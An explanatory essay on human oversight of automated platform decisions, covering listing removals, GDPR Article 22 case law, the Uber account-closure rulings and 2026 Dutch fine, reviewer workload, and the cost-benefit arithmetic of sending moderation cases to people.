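# Human oversight of automated decisions on online platforms with several sides

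## What does it mean for people to oversee a platform's automated decisions?

A platform with several sides is a business that brings together at least two groups who want something from each other. Examples in *Taming Platform Power* (Rahman, Karunakaran and Cameron, 2024) include Amazon, which connects shoppers with merchants; Uber, which connects passengers with drivers; Airbnb, which connects travellers with hosts; and Apple's App Store, which connects phone owners with app developers. Social networks are also platforms of this kind, connecting people who post, people who read and companies that advertise. Each group comes because the others are there. A platform therefore becomes more useful as it grows, and people who dislike its decisions have fewer places to go.

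Software makes a great many of those decisions, mainly because there are too many for any workforce to handle in time. In one three-month period, YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments, according to Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024).

Human oversight is any arrangement by which people watch, correct, change or stop an automated system. It can take the form of human review, in which a person examines a single decision before or after it takes effect, or systemic oversight, which concerns the system's rules, targets and error rates.

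### Ranking, moderation and allocation

Ranking determines whom users see. Attention falls off quickly down a page of search results, so a seller who moves up takes attention from one who is pushed down. An item's or seller's exposure is the share of user attention it receives from its positions. A seller who drops from third place to thirtieth is usually not told, and may not know what day it happened.

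Moderation determines which content stays up and who keeps an account. Removals and suspensions are the easiest kind of decision to contest because each happens on a specific date and affects a specific person.

Allocation determines who gets work and at what price. A ride-hailing app offers a trip to one driver at a stated fare, and other drivers nearby may never learn about the trip.

Moderation, ranking and allocation decisions can overlap. A marketplace can moderate a suspicious listing by moving it to the bottom of the results instead of removing it. When a courier platform closes a worker's account, temporarily or permanently (a deactivation), that moderation decision also prevents the worker from being allocated jobs while the account is closed.

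### A listing disappears

Suppose a marketplace seller offers branded headphones at a third below the usual price. A classifier, a program trained on past examples to sort items into categories, scores the listing by comparing its photographs, text, price and seller history with those of earlier counterfeits. The score is above the platform's limit, so the platform removes the listing. The headphones may be fakes, or they may be genuine stock that the seller bought from a bankrupt shop.

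An affected party is anyone whose interests a decision touches, including people who never hear of it. This removal has at least five.

| Affected party | If the headphones were fake | If they were genuine | Does this party find out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The seller | Loses sales it had no right to, perhaps the account | Loses lawful sales, and may hold stock it cannot shift | Usually, from a notice |
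| Buyers | Escape a bad and possibly unsafe product | Lose a cheaper offer | Rarely; they see only the offers that remain |
| A rival seller | Wins back customers lost to a fake | Gains customers by accident | No notice, though it may notice the extra orders |
| The brand owner | Keeps its name off poor goods | Loses an outlet, or is glad to see a discounter go | If it reported the listing; otherwise not necessarily |
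| The platform | Keeps buyers' trust and avoids refunds | Loses commission and a seller's goodwill | Of the removal, always; of the mistake, only if somebody complains or checks |

In the European Union, the seller's notice is legally called a statement of reasons. It must set out what the platform restricted, on what grounds, and whether automation played a part. No one has to give the buyers or the rival seller anything similar.

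The platform knows more than any other party. Rahman and colleagues compare its owner to a third party who profits from standing between two others, since all the data and transactions pass through the platform. In their example, Amazon can see which products have potential, bring out its own versions and undercut the sellers who found the market. On such a marketplace, the company that ran the classifier may also be the rival that gains from a wrong removal. Platform companies respond to demands for more openness by arguing that customers and providers who know enough about each other can bypass the platform and deal directly. Privacy, data protection and competition law also limit what platforms may disclose.

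Real marketplaces work roughly like this. Amazon says its systems monitor selling accounts for risk signals, and an investigation using "automated and/or human review" follows. It reports that its controls blocked more than 99% of suspected infringing listings before a brand had to find and report them. Manchester (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, relays a newer figure of 99.9%. Amazon also reports one case in which it blocked such listings eight days before the brand owner shared its intellectual property with the company.

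These percentages measure how often Amazon acted before the brand did. They don't show how many blocked listings were genuine. An anonymous seller commenting under Amazon's *How we're using AI innovations to stop fraud and counterfeits* in the seller forum wished the company would publish that number.

### Where a person can stand

Whether a person took part in removing the headphones depends on how broadly one defines the task. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define a "human in the loop" as an individual involved in a particular decision, because lawmakers tend to think of it that way, but they call their own definition misleading. If a lift's task, for example, is to travel to the floor someone has requested, no human is in the loop, because lifts no longer have operators. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop. Likewise, the removal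 of the headphones may have involved nobody, or a dozen people, from the engineer who picked the training examples to the clerk who answers the seller's email. Crootof and colleagues worry that lawmakers who look only at the last step will regulate the clerk's work but overlook earlier choices such as the engineer's.

People can enter at five points, and each lets them catch different mistakes.

People can oversee automated decisions by writing the rules and targets. Someone has to define a counterfeit, choose the past cases used to train the classifier, and set the score at which the platform removes a listing. In a hypothetical marketplace with a million listings, 10,000 are fakes. With a low threshold, the classifier might catch 95% of the fakes and wrongly flag 1% of the genuine listings. The platform would then remove 9,500 fakes and 9,900 genuine listings, so more than half of its removals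 would be wrong even though it left 99% of genuine listings alone. With a higher threshold, the classifier might catch 80% of the fakes and flag only 0.1% of the genuine listings. The platform would then remove 8,000 fakes and 990 genuine listings, but leave 2,000 fakes on sale instead of 500.

The choice of limit shifts harm between sellers on one side and buyers and brand owners on the other, across thousands of listings at a time. People who review listings one by one do not make that choice, but people who write rules cannot foresee every unusual case, such as a bankrupt shop.

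A person can also approve each removal before it takes effect. Only this form of oversight spares the honest seller the loss altogether. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, treats oversight of a system in operation as the most consequential kind, since someone can still step in before an output does damage. But a fake stays on sale while its removal awaits approval, and approval takes labour. At five minutes each, the 19,400 listings flagged under the low limit would take about 1,600 hours. Platforms have reason to shorten these reviews, and the EDPS describes social media moderators, often employed by subcontractors, who must judge flagged material within seconds. The approver also sees only what the classifier flagged, which excludes the 500 fakes it missed.

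Approval is also vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion when they should not. A reviewer who sees "97% likely counterfeit" above the headphones may stop looking for signs that they are genuine.

Someone may instead watch the running system as a whole, with a view of removals per hour and per brand and the power to halt them. This person will see a jump in removals if a software update causes the classifier to flag every listing of one brand, but a constant error rate of 1% produces no jump. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983, in a passage that EDPS quotes, that the job is odd: the company installed the automatic system because it does the work better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working. The watcher also can't count on a warning about unusual cases, because a system passes hard cases to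 a person only if its designers built in a way to do so.

An appeal lets the seller present the liquidator's invoice, which neither the classifier nor the person who approved the removal had access to. An internal complaint, which is a user's appeal to the platform itself, can therefore uncover mistakes that reviewing the listing alone would not reveal. However, someone must know about the decision and think an appeal is worth the effort. Buyers who would have liked cheaper headphones do not appeal, and neither do sellers who have given up. The reversal rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that the platform changes, is therefore not the share of all decisions that are wrong.

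Finally, auditors can draw a random sample afterwards and examine it slowly. If they check 400 removals and find 40 mistakes, they can estimate the error rate for removals at 10%, give or take about 3 percentage points, whether or not anyone complained. They should also sample listings that stayed up, or they will learn nothing about missed fakes. But an audit comes too late to help the sellers in the sample, and it reveals little about small groups. If liquidation stock makes up 2% of removals, the 400 cases will include about eight such listings, too few to show whether the classifier treats these sellers badly.

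People assigned to oversee a system can do little without the means to do so. EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues: a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The condition about intentions is easy to overlook. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices, but management set targets that favoured volume over accuracy, and many employees passed the notices on without proper review. A marketplace that pays its reviewers per closed case risks the same result. European data protection law has its own test for whether a person's involvement in a decision is meaningful.

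### What the person is there to do

Rules that require a human seldom state why. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible purposes, and do not claim that the list is complete.

The most obvious purpose of oversight is to correct errors, which come in three forms. A classifier may simply be wrong about whether a pair of headphones is fake. It may apply a sound generalisation to a case it doesn't fit. For example, a price a third below normal often signals a fake, but not when the seller is liquidating stock. Or it may flag sellers from one country too readily because past enforcement concentrated on them. Some evidence suggests that human review reduces errors, up to a point. Michigan ran a system that accused benefit claimants of fraud without any human involvement, and a later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. When a person had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. That is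 still a very high error rate, and the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways.

A human may also take over when the system breaks down, or give reasons that the seller can understand and dispute. Another purpose is to protect dignity. The strong argument is that letting a machine alone decide about a person treats that person as an object, so a human's presence is itself a mark of respect. The weaker argument, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, is that the human matters for what they do, such as listening to the seller's account or considering the circumstances.

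Oversight also means that someone should be accountable for the outcome. But the employee nearest to a failure may take the blame, which protects the people who designed or bought the system. The researcher M.C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, because the employee absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

The remaining purposes of human oversight have less to do with the quality of the decision. Involving a person can slow a process down, preserve a job, help users deal with the software, or show that the company has done something.

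A design that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another, because each requires different powers. Crootof and colleagues note that a person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while a person who gives reasons needs to understand how the system reached it but does not need the power to change it. Someone whose function is to take the blame may only need to be present. If the marketplace hires agents who can explain the removal but cannot restore the listing, the seller gets an explanation, but mistaken removals stand. If it hires approvers who see 200 listings an hour, they will catch some obvious errors, but no seller gets a hearing. A compulsory 48-hour delay before removal protects the liquidator's customer but exposes buyers to two more days of fakes, which matters more if the product is a phone charger that can catch fire.

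The hardest of these conflicts is between correcting a single case and improving the system. In a Verfassungsblog article on complaints under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, Griffin and Stallman argue that a smaller, better-paid staff of experts should study representative samples and use the results to improve the software, rather than have a person glance at every complaint. They do not believe that a brief look at a user's post by a badly treated worker on the other side of the world serves anyone's dignity. Their proposal is persuasive as a way to lower the error rate, since a person can notice little in a few seconds. But a better classifier next year would only help future sellers, and the seller with the genuine headphones needs the listing back this week.

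Griffin and Stallman accept part of that objection. They think users who lose a whole account should generally be able to reach a person and have a real exchange, with narrow exceptions such as spam. Lesser measures, such as hiding a comment, call for less human contact. The headphones case falls in between, because for a seller with only one product, losing the listing is much the same as losing the account.

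## When does a person's involvement count as a real decision?

In the EU, whether the headphones seller can insist on a person's judgment depends on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This is a good deal narrower than the ban on fully automated decision-making that *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators* (Associated Press, 2026) describes.

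### The elements of Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions about a living person, so it helps at most one of the five parties the removal affects. A seller who trades under her own name can rely on it, but a limited company selling the same headphones can't, because the GDPR doesn't protect companies. The buyers who lose a cheaper offer and the rival who gains orders can't rely on it either, because the decision wasn't about them.

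Article 22 applies only if the decision also rests solely on automated processing. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), quotes joint guidelines from the EU's privacy regulators, under which a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement or making a token gesture. Paying somebody just to click "confirm" is therefore not enough. A decision is solely automated unless there was meaningful human intervention, meaning that somebody had the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result.

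Article 22 also requires that the decision have a legal or similarly significant effect. Ending a driver's contract has a legal effect, and cutting off her income has a similarly significant one. Choosing which advertisement she sees generally has neither effect, as the trade publication PPC Land notes. Measures less drastic than ending a contract are harder to classify, though a Dutch court has applied Article 22 to reduced visibility on X.

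A decision that meets all these conditions is still lawful if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Consent is a weak legal basis for a platform that hands out work, because a driver who must agree or lose the job has not agreed freely. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

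A platform that relies on contract or consent must offer safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. It must also tell people that it makes decisions automatically and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

The legal effect of human review depends on when it happens. If a reviewer really decides before the platform closes a driver's account, Article 22 does not apply. If the driver can reach a reviewer only afterwards, the review is a safeguard for an automated decision that an exception already allowed. Without an exception, offering an appeal does not make the automated closure lawful.

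### When a score settles the matter

In many decisions, one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

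The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were worried that if only the lender's step counted, SCHUFA would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to object before it protects them.

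A marketplace that buys fraud scores from an outside firm is in much the same position as the lender. If the marketplace closes nearly every account above a certain score, the outside firm may be making the decision in the legal sense. The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance counts as strong.

According to a document of the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, the ruling means that Article 22 applies when the outcome depends mainly on the score, even if a person takes the final decision. This is slightly broader than the judgment, which concerned the company that made the score. But the same reasoning poses a problem for a platform that both calculates the score and employs the person who confirms it. Whether Article 22 applies then depends on what that person does.

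### What Uber's risk staff did

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this question in April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA ruling. Uber had sent four drivers messages closing their accounts for fraud. Three of the messages gave no specifics, and Uber told all four drivers that the decision was final.

Uber said that its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud and that two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision, according to BDK Advokati's law firm summary, *Uber judgment*. Uber also said that its internal protocols required the team members to look at facts beyond the software's output. A lower court had accepted this account in 2021 because the drivers had not contested it, and Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

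On appeal, Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the outcome for three of the drivers, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted them or heard their side. According to *April 2023*, a summary by the labour-data organisation WageIndicator, the court also had no examples or numbers of cases in which the Kraków risk team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent. The court concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. It therefore found that the three closures were solely automated and breached Article 22.

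The other driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and he did not dispute that, so the court found it plausible enough that a person had really been involved. The ruling gives platforms a strong reason to talk to people before closing their accounts and to keep records of those conversations. But an interview is imperfect evidence of a real decision, because the person who listened may not have had the power to keep the account open.

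### What explanation the platform owes

In linked cases against Uber and Ola Cabs, another ride-hailing company, drivers also asked for the data behind their "fraud probability scores" and "earnings profiles". Privacy International reports that these feed into automated decisions about work and pay, and that the court ordered disclosure. Uber had objected that fraudsters would use the details to get round its checks and that competitors would profit from them, but the judges did not accept this as a reason to withhold everything.

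In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not complied with the order to give two drivers, from the UK and Portugal, meaningful information about their dismissal. It ordered the company to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an announcement by ADCU, the drivers' union that helped bring the case.

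The term "meaningful information" remained vague until February 2025, when the Court of Justice decided a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria's automated assessment found her creditworthiness too low. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce that result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every computing step isn't enough. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

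Such an explanation to a driver might read: "We blocked your account because 14 of your last 60 trips ran at least 30% longer than the suggested route. We would not have blocked it if you had made fewer than eight such trips." She could check that against her own records and point out that some trips were longer because roadworks had closed a bridge that week. A dishonest driver could also use the explanation to avoid being blocked, by stopping at seven long trips. The Court allowed for this problem. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

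### The 2026 fine on Uber

The Amsterdam ruling concerned four account closures. A far larger case began when 171 Uber drivers in France complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The Ligue filed a complaint with the French data protection authority in 2020. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and it fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026.

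The conduct ran from 2018 to 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. The Dutch authority found that Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If low ratings persisted, the software closed the account permanently. Drivers lost their Uber income while locked out. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, a separate breach of Article 13.

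Sterling's Reuters report *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives examples of what the software treated as fraud: unnecessary detours that inflated the fare, and trips that a driver accepted without meaning to complete. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority CNIL, describes "the complete absence of human intervention". In the 2023 court case, by contrast, Uber pointed to two employees whose work amounted to little. Because the regulator found that nobody was involved, the fine does not help much in deciding how much review is enough.

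Uber rejects the decision. It told the Associated Press that the authority had examined historic policies "that were discontinued years ago", and that it now provides human review and appeals. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped. Uber also told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it did not close those accounts permanently without human review. In that statement, Uber did not deny that software imposed the temporary suspensions.

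Uber and the regulator disagree about the facts on ratings. In Sterling's report, Uber said it had never automated permanent deactivation. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reported Uber as saying that it no longer closed accounts permanently by automation alone. The first statement contradicts the regulator's finding, but the second is compatible with it. Neither Uber nor the regulator had published the full decision when The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* appeared, so outsiders could not check which statement fit the evidence.

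Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one ground, and it leaves out drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published how many there were. The size of the fine also depends on the size of the company. The legal maximum is 4% of worldwide annual turnover, and PPC Land calculates that this fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion.

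Uber has appealed, which could change the outcome considerably, and the European Data Protection Board's October 2026 notice records no final court decision. According to one analysis cited by PPC Land, courts have annulled or companies are challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026.

### Four hundred accounts a day

Neither the courts nor the fine set a minimum, so the Dutch authority's guidance is the most practical description of human review that counts as a real decision. The authority published a consultation draft in March 2025 and announced the finished guidance that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). The draft is explicitly not a checklist, and a regulator's view does not bind a court, but the draft is detailed enough to use in assessing a real reviewer's job.

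If a reviewer at a delivery app approves the closure of 400 flagged courier accounts in an eight-hour day, and breaks and meetings take an hour, she has 63 seconds for each account. In that time she has to open the file, read the software's reason, look through the courier's trips and messages, decide, and record why. If she telephones just 20 of the couriers for ten minutes each, she has about 35 seconds for each of the other 380 accounts.

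The authority declines to name an ideal time per case because it depends on the context, and it accepts that decisions with smaller consequences may need less time. A minute might be enough to hide a duplicate profile photo, but it is very hard to defend for a decision that ends someone's livelihood. At ten minutes per account, the same queue would take 4,000 minutes a day and need ten reviewers instead of one.

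Reviewers should be able to consider all the relevant facts, including those the software never processed. Without them, more time for each review would achieve little. In the authority's example, software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but a manager can see that he was at the dentist. A courier's file should likewise include information such as the restaurant's note that the kitchen was running 40 minutes behind. The screen should also show any risk score in a neutral colour, because red suggests guilt.

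Competence means that the reviewer could make the decision without the software and knows roughly how it reaches its results and how often it is wrong. If one person doesn't have both kinds of knowledge, the authority suggests a team that includes someone who understands couriers' work and someone who understands the model.

The reviewer also needs the power to reject the system's decision, and she must be able to use it. In another of the authority's examples, a manager sees that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has shown him how to change it in the system. At Polish job centres, a handbook told staff that the system recorded every correction, and they rarely made any for fear of punishment. If our reviewer has a target of 400 and must write a paragraph each time she restores an account but nothing when she confirms a closure, she has a strong incentive not to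 use her formal power.

The last thing to look at is how often she overrules the software. This rate is easy to calculate but hard to interpret without knowing how often the software is wrong. Suppose she restores four of 400 flagged accounts. If 1% of the flags are wrong, four is the right number. If 10% are wrong, there were 40 mistakes, and she missed at least 36.

The authority calls the count a starting point and recommends deliberate tests. A platform could add 50 invented files to her queue over a month, each describing an innocent courier and carrying a misleading flag. If she approves 45 of the closures, her review is close to worthless, however many real accounts she restores. Staff who feel watched during testing may become less willing to question the software, so it would help to tell them beforehand that the tests exist to check the process.

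On these figures, the reviewer who handles 400 accounts a day is almost certainly not making real decisions when the accounts are people's source of income. A possible exception is a day when 350 of the accounts were opened in the same hour from one device with one stolen bank card. She could spend an hour studying the pattern and sampling those accounts, then review the other 50 individually for more than seven minutes each. Her judgment about the 350 would concern the group, and she should have to show why each account belongs in it.

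### Fraud that cannot wait

Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said that a human being should have looked at Uber's decisions first. Platforms have a reasonable objection to requiring this. A thief who takes over a driver's account at three in the morning can change the bank details and withdraw a week's earnings within minutes. If software must wait for a reviewer before acting, the driver loses the money.

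The usual reply is that software can impose a short block and a person can review it promptly. Prompt review greatly reduces the harm from mistaken blocks. Suppose software blocks 100 accounts and ten belong to honest drivers who work eight hours a day. If a person reviews every block within two working hours, those ten lose at most 20 hours of work in total. If the review takes three days, they lose 240 hours.

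Even a short block may not be lawful under the current rule. The Dutch authority treated Uber's temporary blocks as decisions with significant effects, although Uber called them brief, and no published ruling sets a safe length. A platform would do better to argue that the block is necessary for its contract with the driver, and to provide safeguards at once: notice, a way to respond, and a person on duty who can lift the block. It could also automate a smaller step. If it suspects an account takeover, for example, it could freeze changes to the bank details and hold withdrawals while the driver keeps taking trips.

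In similar advice to government bodies on Article 22, the Dutch authority accepted that software may select cases as risks so that people can examine them (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). According to a later paper in the Dutch government's Officiële bekendmakingen (official publications), one condition is that significant consequences for the person begin only after meaningful human intervention. The advice concerns public authorities, but ride-hailing apps can also let software flag a case immediately and delay serious consequences until a person has properly reviewed it.

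Fewer cases are also urgent than the objection implies. A stolen account is urgent, but a suspected detour usually isn't, because the company can refund the passenger and examine the route the next day. Low ratings build up over weeks, so somebody has plenty of time to read them before the account closes. Of the practices in the Uber case, automatic permanent closure for poor ratings is the hardest to excuse, if it happened as the authority describes.

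A platform that promises prompt review has to keep that promise even when the queue is long. One way is to lift a block automatically if nobody has looked at it within, say, four hours, which gives the company a reason to staff the night shift. Organised fraudsters would then have a reason to flood the queue, so the platform would probably need an exception for attacks and somebody senior enough to declare one.

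### Changes to the rule in the EU and the UK

The European Commission wants to loosen Article 22. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws proposed in November 2025, would turn the article from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may make automated decisions. The most important change concerns contracts. At present, a company that says automation is necessary for a contract has to justify why an employee couldn't make the decision. Under the proposal, automation could count as necessary even if a person could have made the decision.

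PPC Land wrote in August 2026 that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have looked different under the proposed text. That is probably true of the fraud blocks, but Uber would still have had to show that the decisions were necessary for its contract with drivers, inform the drivers properly and give them access to a person afterwards. The text was still a proposal at that point, and the present Article 22 stays in force unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt a new one.

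The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. Companies may now generally take significant decisions by software alone, provided that they tell the person, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tight restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement qualify.

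The same automated block can therefore have a different legal status in Paris and in London. In Paris, Uber needs a reviewer who really decides before the block, or one of the three exceptions, while in London it can usually block first if it tells the driver and makes a person available afterwards. This puts more of the burden on drivers in London, who lose income in the meantime and have to ask for the review. Many people don't know they can ask. In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

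## Which moderation decisions does a person look at?

A reviewer's time and authority matter only for the cases that reach her, and most never do. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) write in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that automated systems decide essentially every eligible item unless the law requires a human. All three work at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They say people now mostly sample the software's decisions and estimate how many were right. This systemic oversight doesn't settle which individual cases still get human review.

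### From upload to appeal

In May 2023, during a political crisis in Pakistan, a politician told parliament that public officials, including himself, should be hanged. A news outlet posted the speech on Facebook, where users shared it about 20,000 times. The video went through more stages of moderation than almost any other post.

When somebody uploads a post, software first compares the file with copies of known forbidden material or uses a classifier to look for signs of a violation. Users can also report posts. In the EU, trusted flaggers can too. These are expert organisations whose notices platforms must handle first. Meta's systems flagged the Pakistani video 45 times as possible incitement to violence.

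The classifier gives each post a score, which the platform may treat as the probability of a violation. That is safe only if somebody has checked that the scores match the actual rate of violations, so that about 90% of the posts that score 0.9 are violations. A classifier trained mostly on English could easily fail that check in Urdu.

The score determines what happens next. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), software may remove a post when a violation is nearly certain, and less certain cases go into a queue for people to review. Posts with low scores stay up, and nobody looks at them.

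Meta (2024) lists three factors that move a post ahead of earlier arrivals in the review queue: how much harm it could do, how fast people are sharing it, and how likely it is to break the rules. Reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them harmless. Now software settles the reports it can analyse, so a report doesn't guarantee that a person will look at the post. This system gets more serious content reviewed sooner, but a teenager whose classmates mock her in a group of 30 can wait a long time for a review.

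Software also matches cases to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, as Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) explains. Even so, the first two reviewers of the Pakistani video disagreed about whether it broke the rules. Policy and subject specialists then decided that it did not. Meta referred the case to the Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews some of Meta's decisions, and the Board agreed with the specialists.

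According to an older Oversight Board decision, Meta's reviewers had to classify a violation but did not have to record further reasons. A specialist could therefore see that two reviewers disagreed, but not why.

If the platform restricts a post, it notifies the user, who can appeal. The appeal may go to another reviewer or back to software.

### When a case is worth a person's time

A platform can use four quantities to decide which cases to send to a person: the probability p that a post breaks the rules, the harm b of leaving a violation up, the harm a of removing an innocent post, and the cost r of a review. The harms and the cost are measured in the same unit.

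Leaving the post up has an expected harm of pb, and removing it has an expected harm of (1 − p)a. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the only loss from sending her the post is r. Review is therefore the best option when r is less than both pb and (1 − p)a, that is, when p is between r/b and 1 − r/a.

With a = 4, b = 10 and r = 1, people should review posts with p between 0.10 and 0.75. Software should remove anything above that range and leave up anything below it. If a post contributes to its creator's income and wrongful removal does five times as much harm, a rises to 20 and the upper limit rises to 0.95, so a person should review a post with a 90% chance of being a violation.

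Reviewers who watch violent videos all day may suffer lasting psychological harm, and counting that harm along with their wages raises r. With r at 2 and a back at 4, the range shrinks to between 0.20 and 0.50. Once r exceeds ab/(a + b), which is about 2.9 here, no case is worth reviewing.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer leaves up a share m of the violations she sees and removes a share w of the innocent posts, a review costs r + pmb + (1 − p)wa. Even a review without mistakes costs r + pdb if the post stays up while it waits and does a share d of its harm in that time.

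| Situation, with b = 10 and r = 1 | A person should see posts with p between |
| --- | --- |
| Perfect reviewer, a = 4 | 0.10 and 0.75 |
| Perfect reviewer, a = 20 | 0.10 and 0.95 |
| Reviewer wrong 10% of the time in both directions, a = 4 | 0.15 and 0.57 |
| Reviewer wrong 10% of the time in both directions, a = 20 | 0.27 and 0.89 |
| Perfect reviewer, a = 4, but 30% of the harm happens during the wait | 0.14 and 0.43 |

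If reviewers can make mistakes, the range narrows at both ends. The lower limit rises most for the creator's post, from 0.10 to 0.27, because a reviewer may mistakenly delete a video that is probably innocent. Sending more of a creator's videos to reviewers can therefore hurt the creator. The calculation also assumes that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the score, which is doubtful because of automation bias.

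The rule is weak because its results depend on who sets the values of a and b. A wrongful removal may cost a creator a month's rent and cost the platform almost nothing, since viewers will watch something else. If the platform counts only its own loss and sets a at 0.5, then a is smaller than r, and checking a removal is never worthwhile. The same platform may set a very high value of a for a large advertiser. A company can follow the rule exactly and still give no review to the people with the most to lose, which is a good reason for the law to require some.

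Random audits also have to cover posts whose scores fall outside the range that people review. Otherwise nobody will discover, for example, that a fifth of posts with a score of 0.97 break no rules.

### How many reviewers full review would take

Platforms' defenders often say that human review of everything is impossible. Whether that is true depends on what "everything" includes.

For *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the 630.27 million statements of reasons that eight social networks (Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube) sent to a public EU database in the second half of 2025. Reviewing each decision for one minute would take 10.5 million hours. A full-time reviewer works about 880 hours in half a year, so the job would need about 12,000 people, or about 36,000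 if each review took three minutes.

Those numbers are large but not absurd. Griffin and Stallman, in their 2024 Verfassungsblog article, put Facebook's moderators alone at 15,000 worldwide. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators, although it gave no context for the figure, and it would need about 980 people to review its share of the statements at one minute each. At €50,000 a year per reviewer, 12,000 reviewers would cost the seven companies €600 million a year in total. The companies could therefore have a person look briefly at every restriction recorded in the EU if they paid for it. A one-minute look may not be worth the money, though, and it probably isn't when the decision is to close an account.

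The database also leaves out many restrictions. YouTube's transparency report lists 29.95 million actions it took on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its terms, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 0.17 million in the database. TikTok reported 258.69 million such actions and submitted 169.18 million to the database. The researchers can't tell which set of figures is closer to the truth. The platforms' own reports add up to about 794 million actions of this kind, including YouTube's separate count for advertisements. Reviewing each action for one minute would take roughly 15,000 reviewers.

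Far more importantly, the figures leave out everything that software scanned and left up. If the platforms left up 100 posts for each one they restricted, checking those too, at a minute per post, would take another 1.2 million people. That isn't feasible, and it matters because the posts left up include the violations that the software missed. By Facebook's own figures, its automated moderation catches 52% of violations (a recall of 0.52).

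Facebook also reported an accuracy of 1.0000 despite missing nearly half the violations, because accuracy counts every correct decision, including decisions to leave up posts that break no rules. If one post in 10,000 breaks the rules, software that never removes anything is right 99.99% of the time. YouTube reported a recall of 0.9996 for advertisements and 0.0015 for users' content, a gap so wide that Trujillo and colleagues question whether the two figures are comparable.

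### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to reasons for a removal and a right to complain about it (Council of the European Union and European Parliament, 2022). It does not require a person to approve a removal beforehand.

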